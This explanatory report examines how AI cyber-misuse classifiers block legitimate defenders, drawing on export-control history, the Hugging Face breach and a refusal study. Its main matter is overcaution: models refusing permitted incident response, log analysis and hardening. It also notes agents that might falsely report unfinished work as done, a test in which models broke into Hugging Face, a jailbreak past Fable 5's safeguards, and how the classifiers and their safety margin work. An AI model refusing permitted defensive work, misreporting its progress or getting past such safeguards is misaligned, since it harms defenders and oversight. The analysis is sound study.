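# When AI Misuse Safeguards Block Cyber Defenders: Lessons from Export Controls on Intrusion Software

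## Why does defensive security work look like an attack?

Computer security is dual-use, meaning that the same knowledge, tools and outputs serve legitimate and harmful purposes. A scanner that finds weak points in a network works as well for a thief as for the network's owner. AI models can now help with much of this work, and the companies that run them block many requests that might assist a cyberattack. Those blocks also stop some defenders, which here means anyone authorised to protect a system, including incident responders, malware analysts, software maintainers and security testers.

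Governments faced the same difficulty a decade earlier. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary group of states that agree on common lists of arms and dual-use goods to control, restricted tools for "intrusion software". Its members then took years to exempt people who report flaws and respond to breaches. These people are hard to exempt because their routine work involves the same kinds of material that attackers use.

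### One breach, from both sides

In September 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published an account of a break-in at a large, unnamed federal agency. The intruders got in through GeoServer, a program for publishing map data. They used a flaw that let anyone who could reach the server run commands on it without a password. The flaw had become public on June 30, 2024, eleven days before the break-in.

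The intruders had first scanned the agency's public servers with Burp Suite, a product that security testers use for the same job. Investigators later recognised its traces in the web logs, from the internet address that later delivered the exploit. An exploit is code or input that uses a software flaw to make a system do what its owner did not permit, and in this case it was input that the server ran as code. Anyone investigating how the intruders got in has to study the traces the exploit left in the logs and understand why it worked.

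Once inside, the intruders typed mostly ordinary commands. `whoami` gives the name of the current account, `netstat` lists network connections, and `tasklist` lists running programs. Administrators use these all the time. The investigators had to collect the same commands from logs and command histories and put them in order. Some of the commands on a second GeoServer were encoded.

The intruders then planted web shells, small scripts that let an outsider run commands through a web server, and Stowaway, a publicly available tool that relayed their traffic through one of the agency's machines to parts of the network they could not otherwise reach. They guessed passwords by brute force and took over service accounts. CISA examined what remained and published digital fingerprints of the malware files so that other organisations could search for them, but it could not recover some of the scripts.

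The agency missed an early chance to stop the intrusion when nobody noticed that its security software had flagged Stowaway on the first GeoServer on July 15. On July 24 the intruders used the same flaw on the second GeoServer. The agency had not yet patched that server, though its official deadline for doing so had not passed. On August 1, after alerts from a database server, staff isolated that server and the first GeoServer. They then called in CISA, which lost time because it could not get remote access to the agency's log system and had to wait for an internal board to approve its tools. Any delay in an investigation gives intruders more time, and on August 6 they were still running commands on the second GeoServer.

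Incident response means detecting, containing, investigating and repairing a breach. Forensic work is the part that reconstructs what an attacker did from logs, malware and other traces. The US government's guidance, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), describes the repair as deleting malware, disabling breached accounts and dealing with every flaw the attacker exploited, then restoring clean backups, changing passwords and installing patches. Even a patch, which is a software change that closes a flaw, can help attackers. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, pointed out in 2026 that attackers can sometimes build an exploit by studying a patch, since it shows where the flaw was.

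### Reading, decoding and reproducing hostile code

Responders have to examine hostile material themselves because they can't rely on antivirus software to identify it. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *SharpViewStateKing* describes a case from late December 2025, when the centre found what looked like a web shell on a public web server. In the first half hour of the intrusion, the attackers had sent the server 67 distinct code modules, which ran in memory and never touched the disk. The centre ran all 67 through a system that draws on more than 75 antivirus products and got no detections.

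So the analysts decompiled the modules, turning them back into source code that a person can read. They found that 42 of the 67 were copies of one file-upload tool, and that others ran commands or deleted files to cover the attackers' tracks. Each encrypted message also carried its own key, so a defender with the right network records could decrypt what the attackers had sent and taken. Based on this analysis, the victim was advised to rebuild every infected machine, replace the application's cryptographic keys and change all the passwords.

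Attackers also do this kind of decoding. MITRE ATT&CK's *Deobfuscate/Decode Files or Information* (2017), an entry in a public catalogue of attack techniques, covers it because malware often arrives scrambled and has to be unscrambled on the victim's machine. Its examples include the 2025 attacks on Poland with data-wiping malware, in which the attackers unpacked an encoded archive using a utility built into Windows. An investigator could use the same utility to look inside that archive.

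Defenders' written work can look hostile too. After attackers broke into SharePoint servers in 2025, government analysts examined malware that stole the servers' cryptographic keys. CISA's *MAR-251132.c1.v1 Exploitation of SharePoint Vulnerabilities* gives the results, including detection rules that other defenders can load into their own tools. A detection rule describes what to search for, so these rules contain fragments of the encoded malware, the names of its files and the commands it ran. A crude filter looking for attack code would find plenty of it there.

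Sometimes reading is not enough and defenders have to carry out the attack themselves. When somebody reports a flaw, an analyst first checks that the report is accurate. *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, from CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates such reports, places this step before any repair. The plainest evidence is often a proof of concept, a minimal exploit that shows a flaw is real, and running it again after the patch shows whether the patch works. CISA also ended its GeoServer account by urging organisations to test their defences against the intruders' techniques, and to keep doing so on live systems.

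Authorised testers go further and carry out the whole break-in. A CISA team working under the name SILENTSHIELD entered an organisation by exploiting a known flaw in an unpatched web server, much as the GeoServer intruders did. The team was authorised under CISA's agreement with the organisation, but the exploit would be the same without it.

### How an AI model comes to say no

A refusal occurs when a model declines a request or a separate filter blocks it. Developers can train the model to decline, in which case it writes a reply that turns the request down or gives a safer partial answer. They can also run a safety classifier, a separate AI system that reads requests and outputs and blocks those it scores as dangerous, even when the model would have answered.

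Large developers use both refusal training and detection systems. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) describes training models to refuse clear abuse and running detection systems that may block an output, pass the prompt to a less capable model or refer the user for enforcement. OpenAI also concedes that offensive and defensive work often rely on the same knowledge and techniques, and that no system could guarantee to prevent all misuse without severely damaging defensive uses.

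The classifier is separate from the model, so a developer can tighten it without changing the model. In 2026 Amazon researchers reported a way around Claude Fable 5's safeguards, and Anthropic responded by training an improved classifier. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, the company said the new classifier blocked that technique over 99% of the time, but acknowledged that it would also flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. When the classifier blocks a request, the user sees a notice that a different model, Opus 4.8, has taken over.

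### How export control works

Export control is a much older way of restricting dual-use items. A government publishes a list of controlled items, defined by their technical specifications, and anyone who wants to send one abroad may need a licence. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, explained in 2026 that the lists cover software and "technology" as well as hardware. Technology here means the specific information someone needs to develop, produce or use a product, whether it comes as a manual, a diagram or practical help. Governments can also control unlisted items if the exporter is sending them for use in nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or for military use in a country under a United Nations arms embargo.

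In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers these rules. It gives each type of listed item a classification number. Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on that number and on the destination, recipient and use. Some exports qualify for a licence exception, a standing permission to export a controlled item without an individual licence if set conditions are met.

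BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* defines exports to include any transmission out of the United States, in any manner, so sending an email counts. The definition also covers releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country. This is called a deemed export, because the information is treated as having gone to that person's home country. Stanford University's *Deemed Export* (2021), a guide for its researchers, explains that people can release technology by letting someone read it, talking about it or teaching someone to apply it. Two engineers talking in the same California office could therefore be exporting if one is a foreign national without permanent residence and the technology they discuss is on the control list.

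With a few exceptions, BIS does not control information that its owner has made available to the public without restriction, for instance on an open website. This exemption helps academics more than incident responders. During an investigation, a responder usually wants to share a piece of malware with one trusted colleague, perhaps abroad, and has good reasons not to make it public.

The Wassenaar list has no legal force of its own, so each member state has to write agreed changes into its own law. In July 2012, for example, BIS published a final rule that made the changes agreed in 2011 binding on American exporters. SIPRI found that states differ over when software counts as "specially designed" for a controlled item, so some apply the same control more strictly than others.

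### Four ways to draw a restriction

AI safeguards and export rules both need a trigger. It can be what a technology can do, what someone is doing with it, who that person is, or what they want it for. Some of these triggers require the enforcer to find out much more than others.

| Restriction by | Everyday example | What the enforcer must know about the person |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A rental scooter with a fixed top speed | Nothing |
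| Activity | A ban on diving at a swimming pool | What they are doing, but not who they are |
| User | A car-hire desk that asks for a driving licence | Their identity, and proof that they qualify |
| Intended use | Low-tax diesel that farmers may burn in tractors but not on the road | What they will do later, which at the point of sale is mostly their word |

A capability-based restriction limits what a tool or model can do, regardless of who uses it or why. It is easy to enforce but makes no exceptions, so a speed-limited scooter is just as slow for a doctor on an emergency call. Export control lists start from capability because they describe items by technical parameters. Export law also restricts by user through the Entity List, which names organisations that face extra licence requirements. The AI equivalent is verified access, where a company loosens safeguards for users whose identity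 and work it has checked. Export rules on weapons programmes and embargoed countries depend on intended use. Restrictions by use rely heavily on users' honesty unless there is a way to check compliance, such as the dye in farmers' diesel, which an inspector can detect in a fuel tank months later.

Working systems combine these triggers. BIS uses all four, plus geography. It tells exporters to consider what an item is, where it is going, who will receive it, what the recipient will do with it, and any supporting conduct, such as financing a weapons project.

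Anthropic's published categories for Claude Fable 5 restrict use mainly by activity. The company intends its classifiers to block exploit development, password guessing and the rest of an authorised tester's routine work, but not log analysis, incident response or malware reverse engineering. It also says that legitimate and harmful cases differ in who is doing the work and under what authorisation, and that it expects to keep blocking until it has better ways to limit access to people it knows to be good actors. By its own account, then, it would prefer to restrict by user and is restricting by activity in the meantime.

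## How often, and how seriously, do AI safeguards block defenders?

In July 2026, AI safeguards blocked part of a real investigation into a break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for download. OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face's systems while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. OpenAI had switched off the models' safety classifiers for the test, according to techtrenches.dev's *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack*.

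### The Hugging Face investigation

Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, reports that the attack took place from July 9 to 13. Hugging Face announced the attack on July 16, before it knew whose models were responsible, and OpenAI came forward on July 21.

According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the responders had to use a long log of the attacker's actions to put the events in order, pull out traces that would reveal the same attacker elsewhere, work out which passwords and keys the attacker had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. The last job was harder than usual because the log also contained the attacking models' monologues and test code that looked like malware, as SANS, a security training organisation, notes.

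The responders first sent this material to frontier models, the most capable ones available, hosted on their providers' computers. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests, which had to include large numbers of real attack commands and exploit payloads, and traces of the channels the attacker had used to control its tools. Hugging Face did not name the models at first. It published a fuller account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on July 27, and Forlini reported from it that the models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work".

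The team then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines, as Hugging Face did. This kept the attacker's data, and the stolen credentials it referred to, inside the company. Hugging Face said that using AI for the analysis let the team do in hours what would usually take days. A replay that accompanies Hugging Face's July 27 account, *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, covers 17,613 actions by the attacker, grouped into about 6,280 clusters.

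These refusals are awkward for Anthropic because, under its published categories for Fable 5, the classifiers should not block log analysis or incident response. One possible explanation is that the log was full of exploit code, which the classifiers are meant to detect. The usual fallback from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 may not have helped, since the responders also tried a version of Opus, which Forlini does not specify, and it refused some of the work too. The article includes no comment from Anthropic.

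### How much harm did the refusals do?

Neither Hugging Face's disclosure nor Forlini's article says how much time the team lost to the refusals, which could have been an afternoon or much less. The saving of days compares AI analysis with the usual way of working, so it doesn't show how long the team spent on blocked requests before changing models.

The refusals probably did not give the attacker more time in the network. EconoTimes' *Chinese Reports Link Hugging Face Breach to AI-Agent Security Risks* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 was used in the forensic review, after the security team had contained the intrusion, although some headlines credited the model with fending off the attack. A slow review can still do harm, because a company that doesn't know which passwords an intruder took cannot be sure it has changed the right ones. But this is less harmful than an attacker staying in the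 network because the defenders' tools won't work.

Another failure may have done more harm. According to techtrenches.dev, Hugging Face's own AI monitoring connected the warning signs but failed to alert the staff on call. The attacker spread through several groups of the company's servers over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that serious warnings reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

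Hugging Face also has an interest in the lesson drawn from the incident, since its business is hosting models like GLM-5.2. Four days after the disclosure, its website carried *Be Ready Before the Attack* (Boudier, 2026), a guide to running such models for defence that urged every corporate security team to act on the lesson. That interest is a reason to treat the advice with some care, but it gives little reason to doubt that the refusals happened. The company said in its disclosure that it was not arguing against safeguards on hosted models and that it was passing its experience on to the providers.

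The harm from a refusal depends heavily on what the defender can do next. Hugging Face had suitable computers and staff who could run a large model on them, but a hospital or a small firm might have neither. Under the disclosure, one reader asked what smaller organisations should do without expensive hardware, and another replied that four small AI computers would be enough to run GLM-5.2. Even if that is right, someone would have to buy the computers and set them up before a breach.

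SANS draws a similar lesson for security chiefs: "An exception process is not a fallback; a tested model is." A provider may well agree to lift a block for a genuine investigator, but the investigator needs an answer during the investigation. Cisco Talos, the threat research arm of the network company Cisco, argues that refusals slow defenders down while attackers simply choose a model that doesn't refuse. The Hugging Face case fits the first half of that argument, although nobody has published how long the delay lasted. It fits the second half less well, because the attacker was a set of models whose own developer had loosened their safeguards for a test, rather than a criminal who had chosen a permissive model.

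### A study of 2,390 requests

One incident can't show how often refusals happen. The most direct attempt to count them is *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Scale AI, a company that supplies data and testing to AI developers. They collected 2,390 requests that student teams wrote while defending live computer systems against professional attackers in the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition. This improved on earlier tests of wrongful refusals in security, which had used invented requests.

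The researchers studied three models from 2024, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. They used a program to search each reply for typical refusal phrases, such as "I'm unable to" or "against my guidelines", and counted any reply with at least one match as a refusal. The count therefore includes flat refusals, polite deflections and vague answers that avoid useful detail. The researchers also used keywords to sort the requests by type of task, by whether they contained any of eleven words associated with attacks (such as "exploit", "payload" and "shell"), and by whether they contained phrases suggesting the user had permission.

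| Requests | Share refused |
|---|---|
| All 2,390 | 12.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6.6% |
| With an attack-related keyword | 30.5% |
| Without one | 11.2% |
| With a phrase suggesting permission | 21.8% |
| Without one | 11.6% |
| System hardening | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

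System hardening, which means changing a computer's settings to make it harder to break into, had the highest refusal rate, even though it is about as defensive as security work gets. Requests with an attack-related keyword were refused 2.72 times as often as requests without one. Surprisingly, students who mentioned that they had permission seemed to be refused more often as a result.

Campbell and colleagues suggest two reasons for that. Mentioning permission may lead the model to treat the request as sensitive. Or the model may have learned that people who say "I'm a security researcher" are often lying, because attackers make the same claim to get around safeguards.

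### Do the numbers hold up?

The scoring is fairly rough. To check it, three of the authors read 200 replies. The program had marked half of these as refusals, but the readers counted only 35%, and the program and readers agreed on 80% of the replies. This means the readers rejected about 35 of the program's 100 refusal labels and found about five refusals it had missed.

The authors conclude that their rates are upper bounds, but this doesn't quite follow. Their sample of 200 replies included 100 that the program had marked as refusals. A random sample would have included only about 24, because the program marked 12.2% of all replies in the study. If the program made errors at the same rates in the full set, it wrongly marked about 100 replies and missed about 100 others, so the overall figure would stay close to 12%.

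The refusal rates for particular tasks are less reliable, because the scoring errors are probably not spread evenly across tasks. The phrases "potentially malicious" and "potentially dangerous" both counted as refusals, but a model could easily use the first while helping a student examine a suspicious file, and the second while giving advice on hardening a server. Some of the responses counted as refusals, 34.3% for malware analysis and 43.8% for hardening, may therefore be good answers. The paper does not break the scoring errors down by task, so it is hard to say how many.

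Part of the 2.72-fold difference could also reflect the tasks students wanted help with, rather than the keywords they used. Campbell and colleagues describe the requests with and without keywords as equivalent in meaning, but they show no matched pairs, and the comparison group appears to be every request that lacked a keyword. A student who writes "payload" probably has a different task from one who wants help with a firewall, and it may well be a riskier one. A better test would put the same request to the same model several times with the keyword and several times without it. The researchers say they reworded refused requests to remove attack-related terms, but they give no refusal rate for the reworded versions.

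Keywords also account for few of the refusals. The published percentages imply that about 120 of the 2,390 requests contained one of the eleven words, and the models refused fewer than 40 of these. The other 250 or so refused requests contained none of the words.

A follow-up analysis by the same researchers points the same way. They trained programs to predict which requests the models would refuse, and scored them on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A program given only the keywords and mentions of permission scored 0.572, while one given a numerical summary of each request's meaning scored 0.827. Refused requests also tended to resemble one another. Of the ten requests closest in meaning to a refused one, 32.7% were also refused, compared with 12.3% of the ten closest to an answered one. So the models were probably reacting to a request's overall meaning, and a defender could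 not have avoided most refusals by choosing gentler words.

### Does it hurt to mention permission?

The evidence for the finding about permission is weaker than the percentages suggest. The finding would matter a lot if it were true, because telling the model who you are and why you are asking is the obvious thing for a defender to try.

The phrases that counted as a sign of permission included "authorized", "our network", "competition", "blue team" (the defending side in an exercise) and "pentest" (short for penetration test, an authorised attempt to break into a system). But a student who wrote "our network" was not necessarily claiming permission, and one who wrote "pentest" may have been asking for help with an attack, authorised or not, which a model could have refused for that reason.

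Only about 130 requests contained any of these phrases. The highest reported refusal rate, 50%, is for requests with both an attack-related keyword and a sign of permission, and it seems to be based on about ten requests.

Campbell and colleagues tried a more direct test. They had the requests rewritten to remove the signs of permission while keeping the technical content, and the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%, a difference of about ten requests. A model's answer can change from one attempt to the next, so some refused requests would get through on a second try without any rewording. They do not report resending the original requests unchanged, which would have shown how much of the fall was due to chance.

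In an example from Campbell and colleagues, a student asked Llama for a tool to try default passwords on every web application in a network, to train the "cyber athletes" at a competition try-out. Llama refused, but it produced an outline when the request was reworded to describe a "cybersecurity challenge" and the wish to improve "our skills". The two requests were equally dangerous, so the refusal did little to prevent misuse. However, an attacker could also use a tool that guesses passwords. Campbell and colleagues count every request in the competition as legitimate defensive work, which is fair given the setting, but a model that receives only the text has much less information for judging whether a request is legitimate.

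Read cautiously, the results suggest that mentioning permission did not reliably help with these three models, so defenders could not count on explaining their way past a refusal. Showing that it makes things worse would require a larger test.

### What can a student competition say about a real breach?

The models in the study never refused a request for log analysis, which seems at first to contradict the Hugging Face case, where Opus and Fable refused that work.

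The contradiction mostly comes from how the researchers sorted the requests. Their program checked the task types in a fixed order, with log analysis last, and gave each request the first label that fitted. A question about a log that also mentioned malware, an exploit or a breach would have ended up under one of those headings. The requests left under log analysis were presumably the most harmless ones, such as how to search a file for failed logins, whereas Hugging Face was sending in thousands of real attack commands. Anyone investigating a serious intrusion can therefore take little reassurance from the 0% figure for log analysis.

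The study's age is a bigger limitation. All three models were about two years old by the time of the Hugging Face breach. Newer models may understand context better and refuse less, but they can also do more damage if misused, which gives developers a reason to be stricter. The way requests are blocked has also changed. Campbell and colleagues detected refusals by searching the models' replies for refusal language. When a separate classifier stops a request before the model answers, as can happen with Fable 5, there may be no such reply to search. The 12.2% figure comes from three models from 2024 and can't be assumed to hold for the models defenders use now.

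The study also provides little evidence about how much refusals hurt the teams. The authors say they compared each team's refusal rate with its competition score, but they don't report the result. It would have been useful because a student who is refused can reword the question, try another model or look up the answer, and may lose only a minute. The data doesn't show what students did after a refusal, since each conversation is a single request and reply.

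The authors worry more about AI agents, which carry out long tasks without a person watching each step. An agent cleaning up after a break-in might meet a refusal halfway through, fail to finish, and still report that the job is done. They did not test any agents. When Hugging Face used agents to analyse its log, its staff noticed the refusals and changed the model, but a company that left the whole job to an agent might not notice until much later.

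Campbell (2026), in *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, credits developers with real progress in stopping models from helping attackers, but complains that researchers have mostly ignored models' refusals to help defenders. The complaint seems fair when applied to how developers test, because a model that refuses everything would get a perfect score on a test that only counts harmful answers.

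### Complaints at the launch of Fable 5

Almost immediately after Claude Fable 5 launched in June 2026 with a newer kind of safeguard, users began to report that it blocked harmless requests. *Fable 5's Secret Sabotage* (2026), a blog post critical of Anthropic, describes a developer who asked the model to check the security of their own code, which the safeguard treated as a sensitive cybersecurity topic. An immunologist had trouble with the word "cancer", and a botanist with calculations about photosynthesis.

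Some of the blocks had nothing to do with the content. Mike Famulare, a scientist at the Institute for Disease Modeling, part of the Gates Foundation, reported that the classifier switched him to Opus 4.8 at the start of nearly every session in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. In one session he had typed only "hello!", and the model had not yet opened any files. This looks like a system fault rather than an overcautious judgement about security, and Anthropic could presumably fix it without letting through more dangerous requests. The developer's security check is a harder case, because an attacker could submit somebody else's code and ask for the same thing.

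Fable 5's cybersecurity blocks came with a notice. Fortune (2026) reported at the launch that a separate restriction on AI research weakened answers without notice to users. Famulare describes his switch to Opus as "silent", so the cybersecurity notice may not have appeared in every case. Notice matters because an investigator can look for another tool after a visible block, but may trust a poor answer if nothing seems wrong.

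Complaints like these show that a problem exists, but they are a poor guide to its size. *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*, a press report on the launch, estimates that there are 18 to 30 million users and notes that even a small percentage of them can produce many complaints. People also rarely report requests that went through. Fortune gives Anthropic's estimate that the hidden restriction on AI research would affect about 0.03% of traffic, but that figure doesn't cover security work. Even an accurate figure for all traffic could mislead, because most people never ask a model about malware. Investigators need to know what share of their own requests the classifier blocks.

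There is a reasonable case for starting with a strict classifier, because a company can loosen it after launch but can't take back an exploit that its model has already written. The company can also learn from early complaints which harmless requests the classifier blocks. Waiting for a better version is usually a minor inconvenience for a programmer with a routine question.

The argument is weaker for people dealing with a breach, since they need help now. It also assumes that the safeguards will loosen, but the classifier Anthropic trained in response to the Amazon researchers was stricter. Hugging Face's responders encountered refusals about five weeks after the launch.

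## Why can a filter not tell a defender from an attacker by the request alone?

A filter that receives only the text of a request has to treat everyone who sends that text alike. Suppose an investigator finds an encoded command on a hacked server and asks a model to decode it. An attacker checking that their own encoded command still works could send the same request. The text doesn't show who owns the server or who gave permission, which is where the two differ. Hugging Face complained after its break-in that providers' safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker", and a more sophisticated filter could not distinguish them from the text of a request like this one either.

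A filter can estimate how likely a given kind of request is to come from someone who means harm. The company then has to choose how high that likelihood must be before the filter blocks the request. Anthropic's 2026 documents on Claude Fable 5 and its successors describe both steps in some detail.

### From request to block

SC Media reported that Fable 5 launched in June 2026 with a two-stage filter. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Fable 5.1, explains what each stage does.

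In the first stage, a probe screens all traffic by reading the model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally while it processes text. The probe passes on any conversation that seems to be about cybersecurity. In the second stage, a separate language model trained for this task examines that conversation. The system combines both results to decide whether to block the request, and a blocked request usually goes to Opus 4.8.

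The probe can't get round this problem by reading the model's internal state. The model computes that state from the conversation, so the state can't hold more information about the sender than the conversation does.

Anthropic trained the classifier on conversations that broke its rules, versions of them that imitated the tricks it worries about most, and attacks that its automated testers invented. It gave extra weight to long tasks carried out by AI agents, because those make widespread abuse possible. An investigation in which agents work through thousands of log entries is also a long task full of attack commands. The extra weight may therefore make false alarms more likely in the kind of work Hugging Face was doing, though that is a guess.

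### What Anthropic means to block

Anthropic divides cybersecurity requests into four categories and trains Fable 5's classifiers to tell them apart.

| Category | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Writing ransomware, debugging malware, hiding it from antivirus software, tampering with logs | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, guessing passwords, developing exploits | Block, until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to people it knows |
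| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Managing patches, log analysis, incident response, malware reverse engineering | Allow |

The written policy allows log analysis, incident response and malware reverse engineering, so blocking them is an error by the filter. Anthropic calls such a block a likely false positive, meaning a legitimate request that a safeguard blocks.

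Some benign tasks are very close to prohibited ones. Anthropic allows people to reverse-engineer malware but not to debug it, yet an analyst may have to repair a broken sample before it will run on a sealed test machine. A later page, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, updated in October 2026, makes the boundary less clear. It lists incident response and malware analysis as work for verified users, but says anyone can use the ordinary models to sort through security alerts and patch known flaws. A responder could reasonably wonder which description fits a full investigation.

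The right response to one kind of request depended on facts outside the conversation. Anthropic wanted Fable 5 to find software flaws that other widely available models could also find, but not flaws that only Fable could find. Its example is Log4Shell, a flaw that became public in December 2021. If a user had tricked a model into finding Log4Shell then, when supposedly no other tool could, Anthropic would rate the incident as serious. Every scanner now detects the flaw, so the same behaviour would get the lowest rating today. To apply this rule correctly, a classifier would need information about how hard a flaw is to find before anyone has found it, and about what rival models can do that month.

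By September Anthropic had adopted a simpler rule. According to Anthropic, Fable 5.1 lets anyone look for flaws in source code, which programmers write, but not in compiled binaries, which machines run. The rule is based on the idea that defenders usually have the source code of what they protect, while attackers often don't. A classifier can easily check which kind of code a request contains, but that is still only an indirect sign of who is asking. A hospital that depends on an old program from a supplier that no longer exists, for example, may have only the binary. Anthropic accepts that the rule blocks some people who have innocent reasons to search binaries.

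### The safety margin

No classifier sorts requests perfectly, so Anthropic sets Fable 5's classifier to block some requests that it knows are probably harmless. A request has to look very clearly safe to get through. Anthropic calls the harmless requests it blocks the safety margin, and it made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. The company expected this to frustrate users but thought it was worth it to release the model's other abilities widely.

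Most of the margin falls in the low-risk category, which is why Anthropic can describe that category as not highly concerning and still block a large fraction of it. Anthropic has described a narrower aim for its Opus and Sonnet models, and *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* lists only prohibited and high-risk uses as blocked.

The margin also protects against jailbreaks, which are unusual prompts that get around a model's safeguards. A weak jailbreak may get the user only slightly past the point where the filter starts blocking. If the filter blocks only dangerous requests, that is enough to get something dangerous, but with a wide margin the user gets something that was probably harmless. Anthropic says this happened when Amazon researchers found a way past Fable 5's safeguards, since the technique produced only routine defensive work.

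This makes the margin more justifiable than it may seem to someone whose request it has blocked. However, the requests that fall within it come mostly from defenders, because hardly anyone else has a reason to regularly send requests that look slightly like an attack.

### When is a block worth its cost?

A simple rule shows how suspicious a company should be before it blocks. Let p be the probability that a request is misuse, H the harm from allowing misuse, and B the cost of blocking a defender. Allowing the request does pH of harm on average. Blocking it costs (1 − p)B on average, because the block hurts only if the user was a defender. Blocking is the better choice when pH is greater than (1 − p)B, which rearranges to:

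p > B / (B + H)

If misuse would do 99 times as much harm as a mistaken block, the threshold for blocking is a 1% chance of misuse, so the company should block a request even if it is 98% sure that the user is honest. If misuse would do 999 times as much harm, the threshold falls to 0.1%. A serious cyberattack can shut down a hospital, while most refusals waste a few minutes, so a company could reason correctly and still block many honest people.

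In this rule, H should include only the harm that the block prevents, not all the harm an attacker might do, because an attacker who can get the same help elsewhere will do much the same damage either way. When Anthropic examined the Amazon researchers' results, it found that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and its own Opus 4.8, could identify the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code to show how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do that too.

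Suppose misuse would do 999 times as much harm as a mistaken block, but 99 out of 100 attackers would switch to another model if blocked. The block then prevents only a hundredth of the harm, and the threshold rises from 0.1% to about 9%. The company should therefore allow many requests it would otherwise have been right to block. Substitutes seldom reduce the harm a block prevents to zero, because some attackers won't bother to switch and a weaker model may do the job badly.

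Defenders can have substitutes too, which lowers B. If a blocked investigator can get an answer nearly as good from Opus 4.8, the investigator loses little. When attackers and defenders can replace the model equally well, B and H shrink in the same proportion and the threshold does not change. So it matters whose substitutes are better. An attacker who has planned for months has probably had time to choose a model, while a company that discovered a breach this morning may not have.

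B also varies from person to person, and a block may harm someone responding to a live break-in far more than it harms a student. In the example with the 0.1% threshold, the threshold should be nearly 5% for a defender whom a block harms 50 times as much. A filter that can't identify the responder will apply the student's threshold to both.

### A million requests

Even an accurate filter will block far more defenders than attackers if attackers are rare. In a hypothetical example, 1,000 of 1,000,000 security requests are malicious, and the filter catches 99% of the malicious requests but wrongly flags 5% of the legitimate ones. It would then block 990 malicious requests and 49,950 legitimate ones.

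| | Sent | Blocked | Allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers' requests | 1,000 | 990 | 10 |
| Legitimate requests | 999,000 | 49,950 | 949,050 |

The filter blocks 50,940 requests, and fewer than 2% of them come from attackers. A defender whose request is blocked would be right to think that nearly all the filter's refusals are mistakes, and the company would be equally right to say that the filter stops 99% of attacks.

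The filter blocks about 50 legitimate requests for each malicious one, so whether it does more good than harm again depends on H and B. It does if the average malicious request would cause more than about 50 times as much damage as a mistaken block. That seems likely for ransomware requests, but less likely for requests for help scanning a website.

But an average can make a filter's extra strictness look more useful than it is. Suppose the company could have chosen a looser setting that caught 97% of the malicious requests and wrongly flagged only 2% of the legitimate ones. Compared with that setting, the stricter one stops 20 more malicious requests and blocks 29,970 more legitimate ones, or about 1,500 for each additional malicious request stopped. The filter may be well worth having even if the extra strictness isn't.

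The 5% in this example is unrelated to a similar figure from the launch of Fable 5. SecurityWeek reported early data showing that in at least 95% of sessions, no request went to the fallback model. That figure covers whole sessions on every subject, so it can't be used as an error rate for security requests.

### Why long investigations suffer most

Even a filter with a low error rate can still block an investigator who has to send thousands of requests. Suppose a filter wrongly blocks only 0.1% of legitimate requests, one-fiftieth of the rate in the first example. An investigator sends it 6,280 requests, one for each cluster of the attacker's actions in Hugging Face's replay. If the errors are independent, the investigator should expect about six blocks, and the chance of getting none is about 0.2% (0.999^6,280).

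| Requests in the task | Expected blocks | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 6,280 | 6.3 | 99.8% |

This investigator would have an even chance of finishing without a block only if the filter blocked no more than about one in every 9,000 legitimate requests.

The six blocked entries may be important, because the entries most likely to set off a filter are those that contain the exploit or the stolen passwords. A person can skip the blocked entries, reword them or read them by hand, but an unattended AI agent may not be able to.

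Real errors tend to cluster. Requests about the same break-in contain similar commands, so a filter that wrongly blocks one is likely to block others like it. For a given average error rate, clustering means that more investigations have no requests wrongly blocked, while the affected ones lose many more than six. The average rate also comes mostly from people asking more innocuous questions, so an investigator whose log is largely attack code shouldn't expect it to apply. The models refused a large part of Hugging Face's work, which looks more like clustered errors than independent ones. Evidence from a break-in may also contain text that attackers planted to trigger refusals, according to WWT's *Stop Defending at the Refusal Boundary*, a blog post from a technology services company.

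### What if the user explains?

The obvious remedy is for defenders to say who they are and what they are doing. Unfortunately, attackers can say the same thing.

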